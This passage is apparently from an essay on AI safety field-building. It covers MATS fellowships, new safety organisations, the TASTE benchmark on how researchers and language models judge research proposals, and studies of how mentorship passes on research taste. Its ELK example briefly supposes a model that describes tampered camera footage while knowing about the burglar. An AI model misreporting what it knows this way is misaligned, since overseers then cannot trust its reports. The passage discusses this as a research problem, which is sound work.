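Several replies accept that the field needs good founders but doubt that encouraging more people to try will produce them. A start-up that makes something useless will usually run out of customers, but an AI safety non-profit can keep going as long as its funders like it, so its founders must be able to judge for themselves whether the work is useful. One commenter expected young founders to end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote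 it. The commenter pointed out that selling environments had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would follow.

Another commenter recommends getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, because founders have no mentor to defer to and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without a highly experienced co-founder. Someone replied by asking whether Apollo had one. It probably did by the standards of a young field, since its team included people who had already published alignment research, but none of them had decades of experience.

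A programme's influence can also backfire. A commenter who had helped run AI safety recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020 said their most obvious effect on any participant was that someone who had seemed uninterested in AI safety quit their job a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. They concluded that organisers often cannot tell what a programme has caused, because they spend little time with participants compared with the length of the careers it may redirect.

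People have also disagreed about whether MATS still attracts fellows with the judgement to found an organisation. A critic said that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd said this was wrong, but agreed that fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on strategy, and considered that an improvement. A fellow who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes found the criticism "somewhat true", although most people they met in the eighth were very concerned about the danger. If Kidd is right that most mentors want strong experimenters, the usual selection process may not be a good way to find founders.

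In autumn 2026, MATS opened a separate track for founders and "field-builders", people who run training programmes, events and other support for the field. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argues that AI safety has more promising ideas than managers to pursue them, and more money than it can put to use. Fellows on the track received MATS's usual stipend and computing budget.

The mentors are founders, investors and directors of other programmes. One, from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, offers at least two half-hour meetings a week and expects fellows to spend the first week or two deciding what to build. A team at Halcyon, which funds new safety organisations, schedules 45 minutes every other week and wants fellows to arrive with rough ideas. Not everyone on the track will found something. Halcyon's generalists, for example, will match people in its database with jobs at the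 organisations it supports. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists Alex Holness-Tofts of Resolution, one of the organisations MATS credits to its alumni, among the mentors for winter 2027.

The new track could help people who already know what they want to build, but it offers only part of what helped Apollo. Hobbhahn valued getting to know possible colleagues through their research before anyone had to commit to a project, whereas fellows on this track have ten weeks to choose and launch something. The first group finished on 4 December 2026, so any organisations it has produced are still very new.

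## What is research taste, and do alignment researchers agree on it?

Research taste is the ability to judge what is worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. It matters as much to founders as to researchers, and it is one of the main things new fellows hope to learn from a mentor. Alignment researchers do not agree about it very much. When ten of them compared research proposals, their first judgements matched their colleagues' only slightly more often than chance. Some prominent critics argue that most of the field, including mentors, works on the wrong problems.

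### Choosing a problem, testing it and stopping

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, defined taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. *Two rules for good research taste* adds the choice of which papers to read, and calls taste "deeply personal" because every scientist starts from different preconceptions. Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor, defines it more broadly in his series *My research process*, including every project decision that has no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to follow up. Some of this is gut feeling, and some is explicit knowledge of what others have tried and what each technique can show.

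Research taste includes choosing a problem, predicting which experiment will be informative and knowing when to stop, and researchers get feedback on these skills at different speeds. They may discover within days that an experiment was badly designed. But as Olah points out, testing a whole research idea often takes months, so a researcher can test only a few a year. Someone can therefore become good at designing experiments long before they are good at choosing projects.

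Suppose a fellow with twelve weeks has to choose between two problems that John Wentworth uses as examples in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). One is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. For example, if a burglar tampers with a building's cameras, a model trained on the approval of people who watch the footage may learn to describe the footage, even if it knows about the burglar. The other is making debate between two models useful to a judge who knows less than they do.

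ELK may matter more, because a solution would help with any model that knows things its overseers do not. But the fellow may find no way to start on it, whereas they could run a first debate between existing models within a week. If solving ELK would be ten times as valuable, but the fellow is only a twentieth as likely to make progress on it, debate is twice as good a choice. If solving ELK would be a hundred times as valuable, it is five times as good a choice as debate. Two researchers can agree on how to weigh value against the chance of progress and still choose differently, because they have to estimate both.

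After choosing debate, the fellow could test whether it helps a judge answer the kind of question that earlier teams used. It probably would, so the fellow would learn little. The fellow would learn more by giving the dishonest side an argument with a flaw that the judge is unlikely to spot, because either result would change what the fellow did next.

A fellow who chose ELK and still has no ideas after six weeks must decide whether to give up. Nanda advises dropping weak directions ruthlessly, but warns that people who switch all the time learn nothing. Olah suggests that researchers take a week or two every year or two to ask what they would work on if they were starting from scratch, since many grow attached to a problem they took up by chance. A fellow has to make the same decision much faster and with less experience.

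### How often do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) set out to test whether language models can judge research proposals. Hasan Baig was an Anthropic fellow, and his two co-authors work at the company. The team needed reliable human judgements to mark the models' answers, but these were hard to get.

They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had pitched to Anthropic fellows. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have led to these proposals, then to write 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, including one that favoured proposals resembling the human ones, left three proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in total.

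Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation then scored the proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They had six months to four years of experience and were asked to imagine they were mentors choosing projects for the next Anthropic fellows. On the five-point scale, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a MATS or Anthropic fellow might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The researchers also rated their own confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

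Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the first researcher's discussion. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123 comparisons) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
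| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. It helped only when the researchers were strongly confident afterwards, which was true of fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low. Still, it suggests that researchers have some idea of when to trust their own judgement.

The team recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both. But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. These are closer to what people usually mean by a difference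 in taste.

For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence and after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time, though the figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team dropped to meet the limit. It measures agreement only on clear cases, and most choices between projects are less clear.

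The benchmark also relies heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied the preferred answers for 38 and 27 of the 92 pairs. Four supplied none. A model that scored well would have learned mainly what those two people like, although others mostly agreed with them.

### How well do models do?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time with the most computation and 48% with little. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%.

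Some of the errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When the team hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

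*TASTE* concluded that models perform worse than experienced researchers. In the paper's forum discussion, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk to each other and the models had not. An author agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The correction matters because the researchers' own first judgements were close to chance. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A mentor choosing a real project would normally take longer and could ask questions, so mentors may agree more often than these researchers did.

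### Agreement and correctness

Low agreement does not prove that the researchers had no taste. Suppose each of them picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a p of about 0.62, so each researcher could be right well over half the time even though they hardly seem to agree. But people with no taste would agree 50% of the time, and the study is too small to distinguish 50% from 53%. The filtering probably also lowered agreement, because ranking three good proposals is harder than telling a good one from a bad one.

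High agreement can also be misleading, because researchers who learned from the same mentors may share the same mistaken assumptions. Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher whom Olah quotes, said that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people rarely hear about the unpopular ideas that deserved to be unpopular.

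A better test would be to carry out the projects and see which ones succeed, but nobody has done this for the 135 proposals. *TastyBench* (2025) instead defines taste as the ability to predict how fast a paper will collect citations. The paper suggests that this measure may be flawed too, and using it would reward researchers for following fashion.

The researchers in *TASTE* were also mostly at the career stage of recent MATS alumni, so their disagreements are weak evidence of how often senior mentors disagree. Every proposal was for the kind of experimental work that Anthropic, Redwood and UK AISI already support, so anyone who thinks such work misses the main problem could not have expressed that view by choosing between them.

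### The case that most of the field has poor taste

Eliezer Yudkowsky does think that. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment, and set out his argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

In most sciences, he writes, optimistic newcomers meet unexpected difficulties and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. He expects the first major failure of alignment to kill everyone, which would leave no veterans. Researchers therefore have to recognise the deadly problems in advance, without feedback. But they need papers and funding, so nearly all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He adds that the field has no "recognition function", meaning a way to distinguish real progress from work that only resembles it. He concludes that another billion dollars would "produce mostly noise".

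He does not think that hiring brilliant people from other fields would solve this. He argues that they proved their brilliance in fields where people quickly find out who is right, and may do much worse without that feedback. They would not know where the real difficulties are, and funders could not tell whether their work was any good. He concedes that talented people who are young, interested and well read are more likely than most to make important contributions. He would have slightly more hope if funders separated promising large rewards to anyone who produces good work from paying people in advance because they might produce it. An abridged version that MIRI updated in 2025 keeps the criticism of the field and the line about the billion dollars, but leaves out the passage on geniuses.

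If Yudkowsky is right, the way MATS selects people has a serious flaw. Advisers who cannot recognise progress would choose mentors who also cannot, and those mentors would choose fellows who like the same problems.

Wentworth, who has been a MATS mentor, explains how this could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his example, Alice and Bob join MATS or a similar programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, gets some small results and continues that work with funding.

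Suppose ten fellows choose a hard problem and ten choose an easier one, and that one of the first group and eight of the second have something to show at the end. If funders continue to support only those nine, the share working on the easier problem rises from half to 89%, whichever problem matters more. MATS decides on extensions partly by reviewing a fellow's research plan and poster, so it may well favour fellows who choose easier problems.

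Wentworth adds the psychological explanation that people who glimpse a hard problem and see no way to approach it turn to an easier one and justify the switch afterwards. But he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about outsiders because, in his experience, physicists with roughly a postdoc's knowledge often do see a way to approach the hard problem. He blames the field's weakness mainly on recruitment through student clubs linked to effective altruism, which bring in undergraduates who do not know enough.

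*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) had already made a different criticism of MATS. The writer argued that alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science because the field has no settled methods. Universities leave students to absorb this skill from their supervisors by "osmosis", which the writer doubted could work in a programme lasting months instead of years. The writer therefore asked for seminars on scientific method and research strategy.

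The letter criticises the field's taste, but its own strategic judgements have a mixed record. The writer thought newcomers paid far too much attention to large language models, and found it plausible that nobody would use the kind then in use within five years. More than three years later, the leading AI systems are still language models, and most of the influential work by fellows is about them. The writer's doubts about reverse-engineering networks by hand seem more justified after the later disappointments with sparse autoencoders.

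### Replies from MATS and empirical researchers

MATS answered the letter by listing what it already did, including workshops on breaking down problems and individual help with research strategy. It said it aimed to combine broad reading, deep technical work and originality. The writer accepted that MATS already did most of what the letter asked for, but said this had not been visible from outside.

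About a month later, MATS published a post addressing the worry that fellows would simply adopt their mentors' opinions. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without assuming that the mentor is right. MATS also mixed fellows from different streams in its housing and discussion groups, invited speakers with opposing views, and let several fellows change mentors. These measures should help a fellow notice one mentor's mistakes, but they would help much less with a mistake that nearly all the mentors share. MATS said that defining good alignment research was too complicated to cover in the same post.

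When Wentworth blamed undergraduate recruits, MATS replied that undergraduates made up only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so programmes, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. This answers his claim about who joins, at least for MATS, but not his argument about which projects survive. A MATS organiser partly agreed with the critics on that point, saying that some fellows should have a year or two of funding to explore without worrying about an upcoming application. In 2026 MATS launched a Residency of up to 24 months, which could provide something like this.

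Some critics object to growing the field quickly because it could dilute quality. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd responds that frontier AI companies went on to grow two- to threefold a year, apparently unconcerned about dilution. That is a reason to want more safety researchers, but only if the extra people do useful work.

Many researchers who run experiments reject the critics' main claim. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation, because work on problems where nobody can make progress is wasted. The reviewer also noted that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so most of them must be wrong about at least some. A researcher who refuses to work on easier problems may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach. Another commenter thought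 Wentworth was far too sure that debate was a dead end, since the theoretical objections to it apply to the worst case and do not rule out an imperfect solution that works well enough.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability, replied that most work in any field is bad, and that a few people do good work anyway. He compared alignment with the history of language models, when many academics ignored the early papers on making models larger as unoriginal, and nobody could be sure that these models were a step towards general intelligence. Wentworth answered that in alignment the worst work also tends to be the most popular. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. So his disagreement with Gao is partly about how much time is left.

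I find the reviewer's point about theorists the most persuasive of these replies, because it applies to the critics' own choices.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky may be right that the field neglects the hardest problems, but neither has a reliable way to show which problems those are.

### What would count as good taste?

Yudkowsky's test is whether someone can notice deadly difficulties that nobody has pointed out to them. He writes that a real alignment researcher could have written his list of problems unprompted, or could find and fix its mistakes, and that understanding the list is not enough. He does not know how to train this ability. The test is also hard to use because someone with good taste has to judge whether a newly noticed difficulty is real. Critics add that other fields do not work this way, since nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered climate change for themselves.

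Wentworth looks for progress on the hard problems, and a publication or a working demonstration would not persuade him that a piece of work had made any. He asks whether the work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and AI had changed in several unpredictable ways.

Researchers who run experiments put more weight on a record of good predictions. Nanda recommends writing down your predictions before a project starts and comparing them with the results, and Olah suggests watching what happens when other people try your ideas. Such a record would be good evidence of taste in experiments but weaker evidence of taste in problems, because a researcher can be very good at predicting the results of unimportant experiments.

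The two sides come closest to agreeing on whether work lasts. Gao asks whether a method can scale to much more capable systems, which is similar to Wentworth's question about relevance. Researchers can partly check this by trying a fellow's old method, such as the control defence from early 2025, on newer models. Yudkowsky would probably take a failure seriously but give little weight to a success, because a method that works on today's models could still fail on the first one able to kill everyone.

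## Does working under a mentor pass research taste on?

Working under a mentor probably passes on some research taste, but no fellowship seems to have tested this directly. Studies of older sciences show that junior researchers do better when they train among strong scientists. It is less clear whether they learn those scientists' judgement or benefit from their contacts and reputation. Most MATS alumni value their mentors highly, though slightly more say the same about the other fellows.

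### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The main theoretical reason to expect mentorship to work comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who argued that people know more than they can put into words. He called this tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying how it spreads between laboratories. Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot or have not set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

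Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a type of gas laser first built in Quebec. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how other laboratories learned to build one. Laboratories that relied on written instructions alone failed, and succeeded only after visiting, hosting or talking at length with people who had a working laser.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what the instructions left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. But the wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long a wire should be. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a metal frame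 that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Western laboratories needed about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

Working under a mentor could pass on research taste. Papers describe the experiments that worked and usually leave out the ideas the researchers dropped and their reasons for dropping them. A fellow who talks to a mentor every week hears some of those reasons.

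But a laser either works or it doesn't, so both laboratories soon knew whether the visit had helped, whereas a mentor and fellow have no such signal. Some tacit knowledge can also be written down once somebody notices it, such as the length of a wire. Neel Nanda and Chris Olah have both published advice on taste, so newcomers can learn at least part of it by reading. Collins has said that he took the term "tacit knowledge" from a referee of the laser paper, and that Polanyi was more interested in personal understanding and instinct. Choosing a good research problem is probably closer to what Polanyi meant, and harder to learn on a short visit than where to put a capacitor.

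### How mentors try to teach judgement

Experienced researchers recommend an exercise in which the fellow lists some project ideas, guesses what the mentor will think of each, then asks the mentor and discusses the differences. This gives much faster feedback than doing the research. A fellow who brought ten ideas a week for twelve weeks would get the mentor's opinion on 120 ideas, but would have time to carry out only one or two of them.

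The drawback is that the fellow learns what the mentor thinks, which may not be true. Suppose the mentor picks the better of two projects with probability m, and the fellow learns to predict the mentor's choice with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, a fellow who follows these predictions picks the better project with probability

qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)

If a mentor's verdicts are right 80% of the time, a fellow who predicts them correctly 90% of the time will be right 74% of the time. If the mentor is right only 62% of the time, which would fit the low agreement between researchers in *TASTE*, the same fellow will be right 60% of the time. Even a fellow who predicted every verdict would be right no more often than the mentor, so discussing the reasons behind the verdicts matters more than the verdicts themselves.

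Other mentors teach by demonstration. Before the winter 2023–24 cohort, Nanda ran an online course of about a month for 30 people who wanted to join his stream. He did research live, brainstormed open problems and lectured on techniques. The participants then worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and he accepted ten of them, mainly based on their sprint work. A participant in the previous summer's course credited the research walkthroughs and paper critiques with making them more confident and more sceptical. Because the course both taught and selected people, the later success of the ten cannot show whether the teaching or the selection mattered.

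Mentors also encourage fellows to drop weak projects early, which gives them practice at deciding when to stop. Dropping projects conflicts with the need to publish. In summer 2023, more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start. The following winter the number fell, and MATS thought this was because fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of changing direction repeatedly. Concentrating this way probably helped them find jobs, but it may have given them less practice at choosing projects.

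By fellows' estimates, the median mentor in winter 2023–24 spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten-week programme. About half of the summer 2023 fellows told Rocket and colleagues that their mentor discussed only the high-level parts of the project. Such conversations may be fine for learning how to choose problems, but they are less likely to reveal the equivalent of the capacitor, because a mentor who never looks at the details won't notice that the fellow has got one wrong.

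### When Germany expelled its mathematicians

What good teachers contribute is hard to measure because good students seek them out. In the 1920s, outstanding German mathematics students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, so their later success could have come from the professors there or from their own ability.

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3%. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Many of those expelled were among the best in the world, and their positions often stayed vacant for years.

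Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the expulsions as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions for some people but not others. He followed all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by how often other researchers cited the papers that the professor had published between 1925 and 1932, then averaged the scores in each department for each year. His basic equation was

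student's outcome = a + b × faculty quality + c × students per professor + controls

Waldinger's controls included the department, the year, and whether the student was a woman or a foreigner. Controlling for the department removes any lasting advantage of a place like Göttingen, so he was comparing how students' results changed within a department after 1933 with how they changed elsewhere. To estimate b, he used only the changes in quality that the expulsions caused.

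| Outcome | Average for all 690 students | Effect of faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The effects are large, and the students did not cause the expulsions, so this is the best available evidence that a junior researcher's surroundings matter. The study probably removes most of the selection effect, but perhaps not all of it, because the average student changed university about once, and some of the best may have left the departments that lost staff after 1933.

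Waldinger's study is much less useful for isolating the effect of teaching, because he measured the quality of whole departments, not of each student's supervisor. When Göttingen's mathematics professors left under the Nazis, their students lost contacts, references and much of the department's reputation as well as teachers. Some students also lost a supervisor partway through a thesis, and the harm from that disruption is hard to separate from the harm of weaker teaching afterwards.

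Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, used the same expulsions to look at the professors who stayed. The quality of their local colleagues did not affect how much they produced, but losing good co-authors did. His explanation is that doctoral students have no professional network outside their own university, whereas professors do. If that also applies to AI safety, a fellowship should help a new graduate more than an established researcher who is changing fields.

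### Mentors who later won prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, came closer to studying individual mentors. They combined records of who supervised whom with the publications of 37,157 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched each mentor who later won a scientific prize with others who had not won one but looked the same on 11 measures, including citations, papers, number of students and university rank. The match covered the period from the start of their careers until the year of the prize.

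The idea was that mentors with the same record should attract equally good students, so if future prizewinners' students still did better, their mentors must have had something that the records did not show. The main comparison included future prizewinners' students only if they had graduated before the prize, so they could not have chosen their mentor because of it.

Those students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. The results were similar for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. After the researchers controlled for differences such as the student's citations and co-authors, the advantage shrank to 2.1 times for prizes and 1.4 times for the Academy. These smaller figures may be too low, since good mentoring could have improved a student's citations.

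The matching seems to have worked fairly well. Both groups of students got their first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of IQ scores showed no significant difference between them. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the other group, but they later moved ahead.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the students had learned tacit skills, such as how to select problems and frame questions. This fits the finding that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them, so they were not simply inheriting a successful line of research. Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Chemistry World that the results implied "a hidden know-how that passes from mentor to protégé".

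Ma and colleagues' data do not show that mentors pass on research taste. They did not measure tacit knowledge, so they offer it only as a possible explanation. Perceptive students may also have recognised the better mentors years before those mentors won prizes, in which case selection would explain part of the difference.

Prestige is another possibility, especially for outcomes that depend on the opinion of senior scientists. Existing members of the National Academy elect new ones. In the regression, having a mentor in the Academy multiplied a student's odds of election by about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for having a future prizewinner as a mentor. Members may be better mentors, but they are also well placed to support their former students.

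The ten-year delay makes fellowships hard to judge, because even the first MATS participants finished only about five years ago. If mentors in AI safety have a similar effect, it may not show in their fellows' records until the 2030s, and judging by early publication counts could even lead to the opposite conclusion.

### One paper with a top scientist

Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) asked whether writing even one paper with a top scientist makes a difference to a junior researcher's career, in *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*. They studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who had published for at least 20 years. They defined top scientists as the 5% most cited in their discipline in a given year, and checked which researchers had written a paper with one during the first three years of their careers.

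Among researchers who started outside the top 10% for institutional prestige, number of papers and citations, 27.2% of those with a top co-author had become top scientists themselves by their twentieth career year, compared with 15.7% of those without one. For researchers who started in the top 10% on all three measures, a top co-author made no significant difference, and more than 70% became top scientists either way.

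Li and colleagues also matched 4,875 pairs of researchers who had similar institutions, papers and citations in their first three years. Only one researcher in each pair had a top co-author, and over 20 years that researcher received more citations, ranging from 18% more in neuroscience to 37% more in physics.

This is the weakest of the three studies for separating the effects of teaching from those of selection. Top scientists can choose whom to work with, and they may notice talent that does not yet show in a publication record. The study also measured co-authorship, not mentoring, so a junior researcher who ran one experiment for a large team counts the same as someone the top scientist taught every day. It leaves out everyone who quit research within 20 years, so it cannot show whether co-authoring with a top scientist helps people stay in research.

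Contacts could explain the results at least as well as taste. Researchers with an early top co-author later wrote with more top scientists, even after Li and colleagues excluded the original co-authors. An introduction could have led to this without any teaching. Still, what a fellowship offers is closer to a single paper than to a doctorate. The researchers who gained most lacked an impressive start, so the people MATS and Anthropic select, who already look impressive, may gain less.

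### A few months instead of a few years

The students Waldinger studied spent about three years on their dissertations, after four or five years of courses. At one meeting a week, they would have seen their supervisor roughly 150 times. At the same rate, a fellow would have 10 to 16 meetings in a fellowship of 10 to 16 weeks. A MATS fellow who stays for a six- to twelve-month extension could have about 40 to 65 in total, but mentors usually meet fellows less often during the extension.

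The difference matters most for choosing projects, where feedback is slow. A doctoral student may see a supervisor choose several projects and find out years later which of them worked, while few fellows see a mentor choose even one and find out whether it worked.

A shorter period under a second mentor may still be valuable. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut et al., 2018) covers 18,856 biomedical researchers who trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor was more important to their success than the doctoral mentor. A fellowship plays a similar role for people who arrive with a doctorate from another field. But postdoctoral mentors choose people who already have a research record, so selection may explain much of this result.

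Collins's laser builders also needed only a visit, not an apprenticeship. They were already skilled scientists who lacked a few specific things. Some fellows fit that description, such as an experienced engineer who has never had to choose a research question, but an undergraduate does not.

### Mentors and peers

Fellows generally think their mentors helped. In summer 2023, 61% said at least half of the value of MATS came from their mentor. Fewer than half of alumni replied to MATS's 2024 survey, but 72% of those who did called mentorship either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers.

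The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. In the 2024 survey, people could rate mentors and peers equally highly. When the winter 2023–24 fellows chose the single most valuable element, 38% chose mentorship and half of the rest chose their fellow participants.

Peers may teach taste too. One fellow from summer 2023 wrote that the fellows spent the whole day talking about their research and telling each other what would fail, what to read and what seemed important. This fellow thought these conversations had sped up improving a project "perhaps by a factor of 3". The median fellow in winter 2023–24 had two hours with a mentor in a 40-hour week and could talk to other fellows for most of the rest. But peers are mostly beginners, so they may be better at spotting a flawed experiment than a pointless project.

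According to MATS, the mentors who provided less value tended to have very little time or less mentoring experience. Ma and colleagues similarly found that students did worse when their mentor had more students. Towards the end of the programme, one remote fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort had only one meeting a week, which lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and spent most of it giving updates. Inexperience is a concern for a fast-growing programme because many of its mentors will be new to the job. That winter, 16 of the 23 mentors were mentoring for MATS for the first time.

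Rocket and colleagues also found that, in the summer 2023 answers, fellows who gave their mentor more of the credit were more likely to say they would otherwise have worked at an alignment organisation. People already in the field presumably needed fewer introductions, which fits Waldinger's explanation of why students and professors differ.

Fellows who gave their mentor less of the credit were more likely to say they had improved at developing a theory of change, an account of how their research would reduce the danger from AI. The self-reports are few, and the pattern may mean only that fellows learned about strategy from MATS staff and workshops. But deciding whether a project matters is a central part of research taste, and fellows' improvement in this area seems to have come mostly from people other than their mentor.

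### Using a mentor's taste and learning it

One summer 2023 fellow gave their mentor 70% of the credit and wrote that, without the mentor's research taste, they would have worked on "far less promising stuff". This shows that the fellow had a better project that summer, but not that they could now find a good one alone.

Fellows' later research choices would be better evidence of taste than their fellowship papers, because a mentor can improve a paper without improving the fellow's judgement. Alex Cloud, for example, worked on gradient routing as a fellow under Alexander Turner and later supervised the fellows who used it to address reward hacking. He may have learned his judgement from Turner, or he may already have had it when he applied to the fellowship.

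Fellows may also improve through practice. One mentor from winter 2023–24 thought that becoming a good researcher depends partly on spending many hours on research, even when some of them go into projects that fail. If so, much of the benefit comes from having a salary and several months to do research, and a grant might provide both without a mentor.

### Skill, CVs and contacts

MATS's 2025 alumni survey asked what had helped people's careers. An unsigned page by MATS reports the answers.

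| How MATS helped | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Strengthened CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the single item that alumni named most often in the page's table. According to the page's conclusion, though, connections and stronger CVs "dominate the list", and alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials. That is true only if CVs, connections and references are counted as one group, which has 75 mentions in total. But people could apparently choose several answers, so those 75 mentions could have come from as few as 30 people. The table therefore doesn't show whether more alumni credited skill or credentials.

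Skill also ranked first in the 2024 survey. Among alumni who had got past the first round of job interviews, 49% said MATS had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements employers can easily recognise.

Neither survey separates taste from technical skill. Someone who learned to run experiments on a large language model would tick the same box as someone who learned which experiments to run. Several summer 2023 fellows described technical gains, such as going from very basic machine-learning skills to reasonable ones. A mentor's reference is useful to an employer because it shows that an expert thinks well of the fellow, but it doesn't show whether the fellow improved during the programme or was already good.

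### Measuring taste before and after

MATS has come closest to measuring a change in taste with a pair of questionnaires. At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated their ability to direct their own research from 1 to 10. A score of 5 meant that they could tell when they were stuck but could not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant that they could usually find good directions by themselves. The average rose by 1.35 points, less than for technical skill (1.53) or knowledge of the field (1.93).

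The previous summer, MATS surveyed fellows only at the end of the program. Fellows rated their improvement at about 7 out of 10 for directing research and 5.9 for developing a theory of change.

These self-ratings are weak evidence because people are bad at assessing their own judgement. Fellows can become more confident without having improved, and one summer fellow described the main gain as a "boost to self-confidence" about proposing hypotheses. Beginners can also improve and still give themselves lower ratings, because they discover how much they had missed. There was no comparison group, so any ten weeks of full-time research might have produced some of the 1.35-point increase.

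Mentors' ratings would be more convincing, but MATS collected them only once, halfway through, so they can't show how much the fellows improved. Mentors gave the winter fellows an average of 7.2 out of 10 for taste, though mentors do not all use the scale the same way.

No programme seems to have published a test in which fellows judged the same kind of research proposals before and after working with a mentor. MATS now assesses research taste when people apply to its Empirical track, so it already has the pre-mentoring half of the data for such a test.

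## Could organisations get the same researchers by hiring directly?

Organisations could hire some of the same people directly, but they would probably overlook some of the best. An employer can usually tell from an application who is clearly unsuitable, but not who will become an excellent researcher. Working with someone for a few months is much more informative, so a fellowship is useful as a trial even if the mentor teaches the fellow very little.

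### What an employer learns from an application

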